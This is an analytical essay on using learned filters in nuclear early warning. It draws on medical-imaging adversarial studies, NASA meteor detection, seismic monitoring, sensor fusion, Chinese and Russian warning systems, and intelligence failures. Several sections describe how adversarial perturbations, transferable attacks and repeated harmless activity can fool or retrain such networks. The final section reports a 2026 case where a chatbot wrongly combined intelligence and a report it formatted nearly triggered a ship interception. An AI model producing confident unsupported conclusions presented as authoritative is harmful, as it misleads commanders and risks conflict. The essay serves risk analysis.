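The clearest evidence of this danger comes from medical imaging. Scanners often take fewer measurements than they need for a complete picture, and neural networks can fill in the rest. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six such networks against established mathematical methods that do not learn from examples.

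In one test, researchers added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to scans. They were small but plainly visible in the original images. One network, trained only on pictures of ellipses, erased all of these details, and another blurred them badly. The established methods preserved them, which shows that the measurements still contained the information and the networks had lost it.

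In another test, a program searched for the smallest change to an image that would do the most damage to a network's output. Some of these changes were invisible but produced false features that a doctor might easily mistake for anatomy. In a third network, a heart symbol gradually disappeared as the disturbance grew stronger. Again, the same disturbances had little or no effect on the established methods.

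Passing one test did not predict success in the other. The network most vulnerable to invisible changes in the published examples was very good at preserving the symbols, although its training data contained none of them. Some networks also produced worse images when the scanner took more measurements than they had been trained on. A better sensor could therefore make a learned filter perform worse until its developers retrained it.

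Antun and colleagues chose the disturbances to be as harmful as possible, and they acknowledged that large statistical tests might show such errors to be rare in practice. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that a denoiser can make these errors, but weak evidence of how often one would in normal use. Other researchers later replied that networks trained with added noise could resist even worst-case disturbances about as well as a traditional method. *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions* (2020) instead tried to detect unreliable images.

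A classifier's mistakes are easier to recover from than a denoiser's, because a track that it wrongly labels as clutter is still in the data. If a denoiser erases a missile plume, the operator sees only empty sky. Any classifier that receives the denoised data will miss the plume too, and its agreement with the denoiser will seem to confirm that nothing was there.

A denoiser's design affects which errors it can make. A program like DeepDenoiser can only keep or weaken what the sensor recorded, so it cannot create a signal from silence, but it can remove selected parts of the noise and leave something shaped like a real wave. A network that generates a whole new image can also add features the sensor never recorded. If a program like DeepDenoiser uses signal and noise masks that add up to one in every cell, its two outputs together reproduce the original recording, so operators who keep both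 can check what the program removed.

### Finding meteors in lightning data

Meteor detection is the closest public counterpart to filtering infrared missile-warning data. Lightning cameras on two US weather satellites, GOES 16 and GOES 17, took 500 images a second from geosynchronous orbit and also detected exploding meteors. *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (Smith, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes NASA's program for finding the few meteors among millions of flashes.

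The satellites cannot transmit every image, so they send only pixels that become unusually bright. The NASA program groups flashes that are close in space and time into clusters. It then measures nine features of each cluster, such as whether the light moves in a straight line and whether its brightness rises smoothly. Lightning flickers irregularly and jumps about, while sunlight reflected from water tends to wander. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, uses the features to score each cluster between zero and one.

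People check every flash that scores above the threshold. They compare it with cloud images and, if both satellites saw it, calculate its altitude. Lightning occurs at about 10 km, while meteors usually shine well above 30 km.

NASA's first version used rules that engineers had written by hand. It produced so many detections that checking them was laborious, but the checks supplied the confirmed meteors for training the random forest. Smith and colleagues tested both versions:

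| Satellite and method | Detections | Confirmed meteors | Other detections | Known meteors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOES 16, hand-written rules | 28,385 | 466 | 27,919 | 33% |
| GOES 16, random forest | 1,715 | 788 | 927 | 26% |
| GOES 17, hand-written rules | 36,397 | 466 | 35,931 | 31% |
| GOES 17, random forest | 1,880 | 775 | 1,105 | 28% |

The learned classifier reduced unconfirmed detections by about 97% and missed a smaller share of known meteors. Raising the old program's threshold could not have done both, so the classifier must have been better at telling meteors from other flashes. The comparison probably favors the classifier a little, because the two tests covered slightly different periods and the second included much of the data from which the developers had drawn their training examples.

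The developers also had to correct for the base rate. They had trained the forest on all the confirmed meteors but only 2% of the other clusters, so each false detection in the test sample represented about 50 in normal operation. If 90% of a filter's detections were correct in testing, only about 15% would be correct in use.

Even after this improvement, NASA still needed human checks. Raising the threshold enough to make 95% of detections correct would have left the program finding almost no meteors. Lightning caused most of the remaining false alarms. Another cluster of false detections appeared near solar power plants in Nevada and California. A single group of faulty pixels on GOES 17 produced two more clusters over the Pacific, because the satellite turns around twice a year.

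A later version did better. Ozerov, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *GOES GLM, Biased Bolides, and Debiased Distributions*, compared its detections with the list that people had approved. The two lists shared 3,909 detections, while 926 appeared only in the human list and 772 only in the machine's. Measured against the human list, about 84% of the machine's detections were correct, and it missed 19% of the meteors. But some of the 772 may have been real meteors, since nobody had checked the events that only the newer version found.

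Nobody knows how many meteors both lists missed. If the lists were independent, the number would be about 926 × 772 / 3,909, or 183. They were not independent, because people had mostly looked at candidates from earlier versions of the program and the program had learned from their decisions. Meteors that were hard for the program to recognise were probably hard for people too, so the true number is likely higher. The same problem would affect a missile filter whose developers tested it against old operator logs.

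Human reviewers were more likely to approve a flash if both satellites had seen it, so their list contained too many meteors from the area where the satellites' views overlapped. This bias is a sensible way to avoid false entries, but a classifier trained on the list could learn to rate a flash as less likely to be a meteor if only one satellite detected it.

More recent publications describe new software but give few error rates. Smith (2024), in *Finding Fireballs in Lightning*, reports that NASA has added a neural network after the random forest. In September 2025, Utah State University's Space Dynamics Laboratory released StarFall, an open-source program that looks for meteors in the same data (SatNews, 2025).

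Two recent meteors show the limits of the sensors. A bright fireball that many people saw over central Europe on 8 March 2026 left only a faint signal in one pixel of Europe's new lightning camera, according to ESA's *Fireballs and lightning, very, very frightening* (2026). *Multi-Sensor Trajectory Reconstruction of the 24 April 2025 Alaska Fireball* (Scamfer, 2026) describes a fireball that instruments on the ground recorded but both the US lightning cameras and US government sensors missed, probably in part because it appeared in daylight at a high latitude.

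### New weapons, new sensors and wartime conditions

New missiles and satellites can cause distribution shift for a missile-warning filter, and so could wartime smoke, jamming and damaged sensors. Shift can also occur between similar sensors. GOES 16 and GOES 17 carried the same type of camera, but their false alarms differed, so NASA trained a separate classifier for each satellite.

Nuclear-test monitoring shows how a filter can depend too much on past events. Some programs search for waveforms that closely match a recorded earthquake. They can detect events up to ten times weaker than ordinary methods can, but they cannot find an event where none has occurred before. That limitation may be acceptable in ordinary seismology, but *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* points out that it defeats the purpose of monitoring for secret nuclear tests.

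NET-VISA avoids this problem by giving every place on Earth some chance of an event, even if it has no history of earthquakes. When the data centre ran the program on North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, the unusual location lowered the score by 12.7 points, to 821.5. The penalty hardly mattered because the explosion was large and many stations recorded it, but a similar penalty could keep the program from reporting a small explosion with a low score.

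NET-VISA also updates most of its seismic model every week from the previous 60 days of reviewed events, which helps it adjust when stations change. The data centre chose 60 days by testing several periods and counting a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one. If a missile-warning filter learned this way and war broke out suddenly, its model would be based on peacetime data.

### Confident scores for unfamiliar objects

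Many classifiers can give confident scores to unfamiliar objects because of how they calculate scores. They add up the evidence to a total, *z*, and convert it to a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A total of 3 gives a score of 95%, and a total of 6 gives 99.8%. If missiles in the training data are brighter than clutter, an object much brighter than any of those missiles could receive a higher total than they do, and so a score close to 100%, even though the developers had no examples to show whether such objects are missiles.

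Random forests behave differently but have a related weakness. Their decision trees test whether values such as brightness are above a certain threshold, so an object brighter than any in the training data gets the same score as the brightest training examples that share its other features. Ozerov and colleagues warn that the meteor program's confidence score is not a probability, and even a score calibrated on past data may be wrong for a new kind of object.

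A separate check can measure how far an object lies from the training data and mark it as unfamiliar if the distance exceeds a threshold. The check makes its own errors, and it could miss an unfamiliar object that resembles known clutter in every feature the program measures. Even so, an "unfamiliar" label is more useful to a duty officer than a confident guess.

### Training on simulated attacks

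Simulating a nuclear attack lets developers vary the number of missiles, the weather and the flight paths, and they know the correct answer for every track. But a learned program may rely on peculiarities of the simulator, such as exhaust plumes that are slightly too smooth. If the test data come from the same simulator, the program will do well and the test won't reveal the problem.

The seismic researchers reduced this risk by combining real earthquakes with real noise. Missile-warning developers could similarly insert a recorded or simulated plume into real satellite images. The method is less exact for infrared cameras, because a bright plume can saturate a pixel and clouds can hide part of the plume. It also doesn't show how the background would change in a nuclear war. Developers could keep an independently built simulator for testing only, although two simulators may share wrong assumptions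 about an opponent.

### Deliberate deception

Antun and colleagues' search had full access to each neural network and could change an image in any way, so it is a reasonable model of a well-informed opponent trying to fool a missile-warning filter. A real opponent would usually know less and would have to create the effect physically, in front of a sensor it did not control. An opponent who had broken into the computer network could alter the data more freely.

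Tests with random noise provide little evidence that a filter can withstand a deliberate attack. In an image with a million pixels, random noise has only about a thousandth of its strength in any particular pattern of changes across the pixels. An attacker can put all of that strength into the most damaging pattern. A filter may therefore pass millions of random tests and still fail against a disturbance no stronger than the noise in those tests.

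The worst disturbances for one medical network looked completely different from those for another. Two filters of different designs might therefore be harder to fool than one, but attacks on image classifiers often also work on models they weren't designed for. If a filter keeps learning, an opponent could also repeat unusual but harmless activity until the filter treats it as normal.

### What carries over to missile warning

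The meteor and seismic results are good evidence that a learned filter can beat hand-written rules on both types of error. That makes the Space Force's claim of a large reduction in false tracks plausible. The error rates from these tests do not apply to early warning, because they depend on the sensors, the clutter and the threshold.

The most obvious difference between these systems and missile warning is time. The treaty organisation's main automatic list appears six hours after the data, and the final bulletin takes about two days or more. People checking meteors can wait for the next cloud image, which may arrive 5 to 15 minutes later. A submarine-launched missile could hit its target in that time. Much of the accuracy in these systems comes from human review, so a missile-warning filter would have to work with less review.

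Earthquakes and meteors also supply thousands of real examples, some of which independent instruments can later confirm. Neither is designed to evade detection, so the results apply best to telling an ordinary launch from sunlight or a hot pixel, and much less well to an attack by an opponent who has studied the system.

Even nuclear-test monitoring has few actual nuclear tests on which to evaluate its software. The Global Association software detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Even if those tests were representative of future ones, six detections would establish, with 95% confidence, only that the software misses fewer than 39% of tests. They are not representative, because a country hiding a test would probably choose a smaller explosion or a different site. The thousands of earthquakes in the bulletin allow a much more certain estimate of the software's general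 performance, but not of how well it would detect an explosion that somebody had tried to conceal.

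## Combining sensors without losing independent confirmation

A filter that works on one kind of sensor cannot catch every error, but a second kind of sensor can expose many of those that remain. There are two main ways to combine the sensors. In the first design, separate programs assess the satellite data and the radar data, and the system confirms an attack only if both assessments indicate one. In the second, one program takes in all the data and produces a single assessment. Machine learning makes the second design more attractive because a learned program can combine many measurements that engineers would struggle to combine by hand.

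### What each design does better

Fusion makes better use of weak evidence, which separate yes-or-no assessments discard. Requiring both sensors to detect a missile also increases misses. If each sensor independently detects 95% of missiles, only about 90% will be detected by both.

Fusion is weaker against a fault in one sensor. Suppose a satellite and a radar each score objects, and on each sensor the average missile scores four standard deviations above the average harmless object. The table compares the two designs when engineers set each to detect 99% of missiles. The last column assumes a fault that gives a harmless object a satellite score two standard deviations above the average missile's.

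| Design | Ordinary harmless objects reported | Satellite faults reported as missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assessments that must agree | 0.6% | 8% |
| Fusion that adds the two scores | 0.04% | 90% |

Fusion produces about a fourteenth as many false reports from ordinary noise. But it lets nearly all the satellite faults through, because it adds the sensors' scores, and a very high satellite score outweighs a radar reading that shows nothing unusual. Adding the scores is the best possible rule if every signal comes from either a missile or ordinary clutter. It fails here because a fault is neither, and developers rarely have enough examples of faults to train a program to recognize them.

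In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study of Chinese writings for the Jamestown Foundation, Richter and Tom (2026) add that fusion can keep working after the loss of a sensor and can be faster. The first advantage is important in wartime because, under a strict two-sensor rule, an opponent who destroyed the satellites would also make confirmation impossible. Commanders would then have to abandon the rule during the attack it was meant for.

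Software can match a satellite track to a radar track almost instantly, but it cannot obtain radar data before the missile rises above the radar's horizon, so most of the three to seven minutes that Marsh allowed for radar confirmation would remain. If a program that combines the two sensors gives a confident result much sooner, it is probably relying on the satellites alone, without radar confirmation. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in warning systems could give leaders more time to decide, but also warns that it could identify an attack when there is none.

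### How two sensors can agree for the same wrong reason

Separate assessments are useful only if their errors are independent. As the earlier calculations showed, even a small share of common errors can remove most of the value of a second sensor. Machine learning creates new sources of common error that are harder to find than a shared cable or computer.

Infrared and radar sensors can stop providing independent confirmation if the same model judges both. Their tracks both describe a path through space, so a developer might train a single neural network to judge them. If the network misclassifies the path of a falling rocket body as an attack, it will do so for both tracks. Both sensors will have measured the path correctly, so comparing their measurements won't reveal the error.

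Two different models can share an error through their training data. Suppose one company builds a program to assess satellite data, another builds one for radar, and both train on the same simulated attacks, in which submarines always fire from familiar patrol areas. Both programs may learn to rate a missile launched from anywhere else as unlikely to be real. The satellite and radar assessments would then wrongly agree that there was no attack, which could be as dangerous as falsely confirming one.

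Cueing is a subtler problem because it is often good practice. When a satellite detects a possible launch, it can direct the radar to a small part of the sky, where the radar can then detect fainter objects. The software may also lower the radar's detection threshold there. Suppose that when no missile is present, the radar falsely reports one in 1 of every 1,000 checks normally, but in 1 of every 20 after a cue. If it detects 99% of real missiles in both cases, the likelihood ratio of its confirmation falls from about 1,000 to about 20. An officer who sees only the words "radar confirms" cannot tell which ratio applies.

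US ground stations send each message twice. In the instruction that Hayes analyses, one processor receives all the sensor reports, deletes the second copies and sends out the combined results. If the deletion failed, one sensor's mistake could look like two events. A fault in the processor could also affect satellite and radar reports together.

Testers can measure some of this dependence by counting how often whatever causes a false alarm in one chain also causes one in the other. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than 0.1% of the time, they would need about 3,000 independent false alarms in one chain with no false alarm in the other. US operators see more false satellite tracks than that in a month, though only those within a working radar's view would count. The test would mostly cover sunlight and ordinary clutter, and would provide little evidence about software faults,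 cyberattacks or wartime conditions, which are more likely to affect both chains.

### What Chinese research suggests

China now has both types of sensor, large ground radars and infrared satellites. The US Defense Department believes China intends to use them to launch a counterstrike before an opponent's first warheads explode, a posture that US analysts call early warning counterstrike. Richter and Tom infer from what Chinese military researchers write about speed, false alarms and sensor fusion that this posture probably lacks a dual phenomenology safeguard.

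Some of the evidence on speed comes from official texts. A 2015 white paper prioritized early warning and rapid response. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, treats rapid response and missiles on high alert as requirements for developing the nuclear force and contains very little about false alarms. Richter and Tom also cite praise for a Rocket Force research director who had eliminated security measures that slowed command and control. This is weak evidence, since the measures may have had nothing to do with checking warnings.

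Chinese engineers do study false alarms. In 2021, one group proposed a method that predicts where a moving object should appear next and combines several scans of that small area, called a prediction gate. The method works because random noise seldom follows a plausible path. If noise lands inside the gate in one scan out of 100, it will land there in three consecutive scans about one time in a million. Researchers connected with the Air Force Early Warning Academy published a paper in 2019 on the objects in space that cause false alarms in infrared satellites, and another in 2020 on ways to suppress them.

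Richter and Tom found that these papers propose mostly technical remedies and few political or procedural safeguards. They think the military may prefer solutions that don't slow its response. This is a reasonable reading, but an infrared engineering journal would be unlikely to publish rules for authorizing a nuclear launch, regardless of what the military prefers.

The papers on sensor fusion are more relevant. Researchers at a missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a system that combines data from several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and with more automation. Two papers from 2017 and 2018 describe using a neural network to combine a missile's measured characteristics into a single result. Richter and Tom acknowledge that such work does not prove that China lacks a two-sensor rule. They worry that a fused result makes it harder to trace a detection back to a type of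 sensor, and that officers with only minutes to decide may accept a high-confidence result without asking for separate confirmation.

Some fusion research poses no such problem. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reports that a Chinese state aerospace company began work in 2015 on deep learning and smart sensors to combine data from multiple radars. Merging several radars into one radar assessment would still leave the infrared satellites as an independent check. Missile-recognition software could also be meant for missile defence, where a false alarm may waste an interceptor but does not start a nuclear war. Richter and Tom themselves think China's research on detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft is for defence. Such targets give off much less heat than a ballistic missile, so they are hard to confirm with satellites.

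An earlier review, Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018), examined 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI and autonomy. According to Richter and Tom, it found that the writers also worried mainly about false negatives, or misses, unlike US military analysts. Saalman called the review preliminary. The writings came from a wide range of institutions, including ones that work on armoured vehicles and naval aviation, so the result is much better evidence about Chinese military engineering in general than about the threshold for a nuclear warning.

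A country with few nuclear weapons has good reason to fear missing an attack, because an undetected first strike might destroy its ability to retaliate. China should have less reason to fear this as its arsenal grows. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) cites US Defense Department estimates that China had 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024. If more of them could survive an attack, Chinese leaders could wait for confirmation at less risk. But China has also built hundreds of missile silos, and because silos can't be moved, its leaders might want to launch the missiles in them before an attack arrived.

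### Chinese warnings and the limits of published evidence

Chinese specialists disagree about AI in early warning. According to Saalman, one academic wrote in 2022 that AI could make detection more reliable and reduce misjudgement. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyber governance, warned in 2025 that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could make people doubt those systems' decisions in an emergency. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes a continuing debate about the vulnerabilities of using AI to process warning data.

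Others have written directly about false alarms. In 2021 an expert in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, used the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, wrote in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom read this as an indirect criticism of China's own posture. Neither was arguing for two-sensor confirmation, but both examples show that Chinese military authors can discuss the danger in public.

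Richter and Tom name three signs that would count against their conclusion:

- Fused results only advise or support officers, and do not form the basis for nuclear use.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor.
- Chinese leaders or political writers pay more attention to the risk of false alarms in strategic warning.

They found few of these signs in Chinese journals and discussions, but the first two concern procedures and software that any nuclear state would try to keep secret. Suppose that if China had a two-sensor rule, there would be only a one-in-ten chance that it would reveal the rule publicly. Finding no sign of the rule should then reduce the odds that it exists by only about a tenth.

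Cheng also cautions that military texts do not necessarily reflect the leadership's views, and that experts may have little influence under Xi Jinping's centralised rule. But China restricts discussion of nuclear policy, so the leadership probably at least tolerates any argument that reaches print. Cheng thinks China is likely adopting early warning counterstrike but is unsure how much verification it will require. Logan and Saunders (2025) do not go as far. In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, they say China has the sensors, alerted forces and command structures for a rudimentary version of launch on warning, but does not appear to have shifted to that posture yet.

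The same method could give a misleading picture of the United States. A Chinese analyst might read the Pentagon's 2026 request for software to merge sensor and intelligence data and infer that two-sensor confirmation, or dual phenomenology, was no longer a US priority. Yet under its own instruction, Strategic Command uses dual phenomenology to determine how threatening a possible missile event is after satellites detect it. A military can pursue both, so Richter and Tom make a good case that Chinese researchers are enthusiastic about fusion, but a much weaker case that Chinese commanders would act on a fused result alone.

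US practice also departs from purely separate assessment, because a team correlates the satellite and radar reports before making its recommendation. Both designs therefore combine the evidence, but they differ in whether the people who make the judgement can still see what each sensor contributed.

### Russia's missing sensors

Russia may not always have two working sensor types to compare. Four Tundra satellites, the type it currently uses for early warning, could watch all potential launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably require all ten planned, according to *Early warning* on the independent website Russian strategic nuclear forces.

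Outsiders do not know how many of Russia's Tundra early-warning satellites are working. In March 2025, *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025) counted three. In December, *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) said only one might still be working, because the others had stopped making regular orbit corrections. Days later, *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026) partly withdrew that claim. Older satellites needed precise orbits because they looked for missiles against the dark background of space. Tundra satellites can apparently look straight down at the Earth, so they can drift more.

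Other observers found that the high points of four satellites' orbits had stayed over similar longitudes, then began moving west together around September 2025. One observer also picked up radio activity consistent with normal operation. A coordinated move suggests a plan more than four simultaneous failures. The website's author found these arguments fairly convincing but still thought the orbits looked unhealthy, so anywhere from one to four satellites could have been working at the start of 2026.

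A satellite that looks down also depends more on its software, because it has to pick out a plume against bright clouds and warm ground. According to Hendrickx's *EKS*, the older sideways view left the satellites vulnerable to the setting Sun and led to the 1983 alarm.

The radar network also has gaps. Ukrainian drones attacked the station at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 23 May 2024 and appear to have damaged both of its radars. Reports of an attack on the Orsk radar followed three days later, but it is unclear whether that site was damaged. *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026) does not establish whether the Armavir radars were working again as of August 2026. It also does not establish the status of Olenegorsk, in the north-west, where a new radar looked nearly complete in a 2021 satellite image and an older one may or may not still operate. The website's general overview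 lists Armavir and Orsk as operational, but the August post is the better guide because it is more detailed.

Russia has been without warning satellites before. The Moscow Times (2015) quoted an unnamed Defence Ministry source who said the country was not entirely blind, because satellites detected launches only about a minute sooner than radars. A minute is much less than the delay in Marsh's model, and the source had an obvious reason to play down the gap. The analyst Podvig gave a better reason for calm in a history of the Russian system, writing that the Soviet Union never had sensors that could detect every possible launch and partly for that reason gave early warning a rather limited role in its nuclear operations.

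Without satellite data, a strict two-sensor rule could never confirm an attack, so commanders might relax it without admitting how much protection they had lost. A program that combines data from both sensors would still produce a result, but it would need a way to track which sensors were working. If it counted a damaged radar's lack of detections as evidence that no missile was there, it could miss an attack. If it excluded the radar, the result would depend on the satellites alone, even though the display might look the same as before.

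### Keeping the separate assessments beside the fused one

Designers can get much of the benefit of fusion without giving up independent confirmation. The simplest way is to show a fused verdict beside a satellite assessment and a radar assessment that each use only their own data. Disagreements between the three would then be informative:

| Satellite alone | Radar alone | Fused verdict | Most likely interpretation |
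|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Strong | A confirmed missile, unless both chains share an error |
| Strong | Working and in view, but detects nothing | Strong | One sensor has outweighed the other, perhaps because of a fault |
| Weak | Weak | Strong | Two faint signals fit together, so officers should look closer |
| Strong | Strong | Weak | The fusion software may be wrong |

Fusion helps most in the third row, because separate yes-or-no assessments might have discarded both signals. The two designs could therefore be used at different levels. A strong fused verdict could be enough to draw a duty officer's attention to a track, while a conference about a possible attack would also require the separate assessments to agree.

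Engineers can also limit how much any one sensor contributes. If the fused program in the first table capped each sensor's score at the average for a missile, it would still detect about 99% of missiles and report about 0.04% of ordinary harmless objects, but the share of satellite faults it reported would fall from 90% to 24%. That is still three times the share for separate assessments. The calculation assumes that the fault affects only one sensor, and a cap would do little against an error in both.

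Another check is to rerun the program with each sensor left out in turn. If an attack disappears from the display when the program runs without the satellite data, officers know that the radar does not support it. Developers would have to train and test the program with missing inputs, because a neural network that has always received both types of data may behave unpredictably with only one.

These arrangements take more computing and give officers more to read when they have very little time. They also depend on keeping the original data. A radar assessment made after a satellite cue is not fully independent, so the system should record whether the radar had a cue, what threshold it used and whether it would have reported the object without the cue.

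## Filtering intelligence reports as well as sensor data

Missile warning has always depended on more than sensors. Under the NORAD rule that Bruce Blair described, a false intelligence report could help turn one sensor error into a high-confidence warning. In 2026 the Pentagon requested software that would merge sensor data with classified reports, which would link the two kinds of evidence even more closely. But intelligence reports are much harder to filter than infrared data.

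Intelligence reports are harder to filter than sensor data partly because people change their behavior when they know they are being watched, while natural sources of false alarms, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds, do not. In 1995 the US ambassador in Delhi used satellite photographs to show Indian officials that the United States knew about preparations at their nuclear test site. India held off, learned what the satellites could see, and hid its later work so well that its tests in May 1998 took the United States by surprise. A program trained on the signs from 1995 would have looked for activity that India had learned to hide.

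Intelligence reports also duplicate one another. Two reports from different agencies may be worded differently but go back to the same informant, whereas two satellites that detect the same plume have made separate measurements.

The hardest problem is that analysts are looking for an intention rather than a physical event such as a missile launch. A leader may not have decided yet, or may change the plan after an agent has reported it correctly. In the winter of 1939–40 a German officer, Hans Oster, repeatedly warned the Dutch military attaché in Berlin of Hitler's planned attack in the west. Hitler postponed it more than two dozen times, and by May 1940, when the warning was right, Dutch commanders had lost much of their faith in the source. A developer who labelled the earlier warnings as false would train a program to discount a source like Oster in the same way.

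### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter brought the engineering terms "signal" and "noise" into the study of surprise attack. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a signal is a clue that points to a particular danger, and noise is the irrelevant or contradictory clues around it. US code-breakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and she argued that the government had plenty of relevant material. But it also had material that pointed to sabotage, or to attacks on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union.

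In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of warships in Pearl Harbor by area. After the attack the request looked like a bombing plan, but at the time it was one of many Japanese requests for information about ships in various ports.

A developer who collects examples of past surprise attacks to train a filter already knows which clues mattered, and will tend to describe them more clearly than analysts saw them at the time. The filter would do well on these examples and much worse on incoming reports.

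Two sensors worked on the morning of the attack, but people discounted what they had detected. An army radar picked up the approaching aircraft, but the officer on duty took them for American bombers that were due from California. A destroyer had also attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance, but Admiral Kimmel, the fleet commander, waited for confirmation because he had received so many false submarine reports.

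The historian David Kahn disagreed with Wohlstetter, arguing in 1991 that the main failure was in collecting intelligence, since no decoded message had named Pearl Harbor as a target. If he is right, a better filter would have helped only a little. Wohlstetter's account fits the last hours before the attack better than the preceding months, because the radar and the destroyer supplied direct evidence.

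### Why more warnings can mean less belief

Kimmel's caution illustrates a problem that the political scientist Richard Betts described in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). A more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, so people come to doubt its warnings and respond more slowly, which offsets some of the gain in detection.

Suppose a warning office lowers its threshold and detects 95% of coming attacks instead of 80%. If the extra false alarms cut the chance that leaders act on a warning from 90% to 60%, they will act on only 57% of attacks, down from 72%. The usual formula for setting a threshold omits this effect of false alarms because it treats the response to an alarm as fixed.

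In May 1973, Israel mobilised some of its forces after signs of an Egyptian attack, but no attack came. Its leaders were then reluctant to pay for another mobilisation in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. The May warning may not have been an error, since Egypt could have changed its plans.

Betts concluded that some intelligence failures are inevitable and that governments should prepare to survive them. His argument favours a filter whose alerts first trigger responses that cause little disruption, such as a review by an analyst. An analyst can check many doubtful reports without losing much faith in the system, but a president woken for a false alarm is likely to trust it less.

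### RYaN and the scoring of Soviet fears

The Soviet Union tried to detect whether an enemy intended to attack by collecting hundreds of small signs and scoring its own strength on a computer. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a joint programme called RYaN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

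Much of the detail comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence and later published KGB instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. In February 1983 Moscow told the London station to watch for lit windows and extra cars at government buildings, unusual movements by senior officials, and blood drives. It was also interested in church leaders and bankers, who it thought might be warned of a war in advance. An East German catalogue from 1984 listed nearly 300 indicators, covering politics, military activity, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy.

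Many of these indicators were sensible individually, because a government expecting nuclear war might well work late and store blood. But an office may also be lit for a budget deadline or for the cleaners. If each of 300 indicators had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, about 15 would appear in an average month of peacetime. Officers needed to know the normal level to recognise a change, but Moscow knew little about normal British life. For example, it wanted to know the price paid to blood donors, although donors in Britain are unpaid.

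RYaN's computer model rated the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a review completed in February 1990 by a board that advises the US president on intelligence and declassified in 2015, is the fullest official account. According to the review, the model used about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political strength, including factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. It fixed US power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. The experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at a score of 60, and preferably 70, but dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 its score had fallen to 45.

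The rating was very weak evidence of an attack, despite its apparent precision. A large gap in power might tempt an opponent, but the gap would also exist on every day the opponent did nothing. The rating could at most inform the base rate, and nobody could check the 40,000 weights against real cases. Soviet and East German officers also wanted computers to process the indicators themselves, but it is unclear how far they got.

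The programme's demands distorted the reports it received, so the reports reflected Moscow's anxiety as well as Western behaviour. Gordievsky said that he and his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming, but Moscow required them to report alarming signs, so they did. Moscow took the reports as evidence of danger and asked for more. A week without alarming signs should have counted as evidence against an attack, but officers had little reason to report one.

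In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. According to Gordievsky, Moscow wrongly told its stations during the exercise that US bases had gone on alert, and asked them to look for further preparations. The 1990 review also describes higher readiness among some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland. It concluded that Soviet fears had probably been genuine and that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger". It criticised US intelligence estimates from 1984 for stating too confidently that the Soviet leaders did not expect a war.

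Several historians doubt that RYaN or Able Archer brought the world so close to disaster. Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that RYaN was still at an early stage in 1983, and that Soviet leaders did not seriously mistake the exercise for an attack. Vojtech Mastny and Mark Kramer have also questioned the war-scare account, and Kramer found no sign in Politburo records that the leadership had discussed Able Archer. East Germany had a spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, who later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing to attack. A well-placed informant was more useful than reports of hundreds of lit windows, although Rupp had an obvious interest in presenting himself as a peacemaker.

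The review relied on US intelligence rather than Soviet leaders' own papers, so the historians have better evidence about what those leaders believed. The historians have less reason to doubt that the reporting was distorted, because Gordievsky's description of the distortion fits the surviving instructions. A badly designed filter can corrupt the reports it receives even if no leader acts on them.

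### The Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, commanders across the US military received an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship before officials discovered that the report was wrong and that an analyst had used AI to prepare it, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

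Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays CNN's account, reports that the analyst, at Special Operations Command, gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report.

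The second step may have been as harmful as the first. Officers would probably have questioned the answer if they had recognized it as a chatbot's, but they were used to trusting reports in that format. As with the exercise data on NORAD's screens in 1979, the people who read the report could not see where its contents had come from. Officials looked at it more closely only shortly before the planned operation, and nobody has publicly explained what made them do so.

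The story rests entirely on unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

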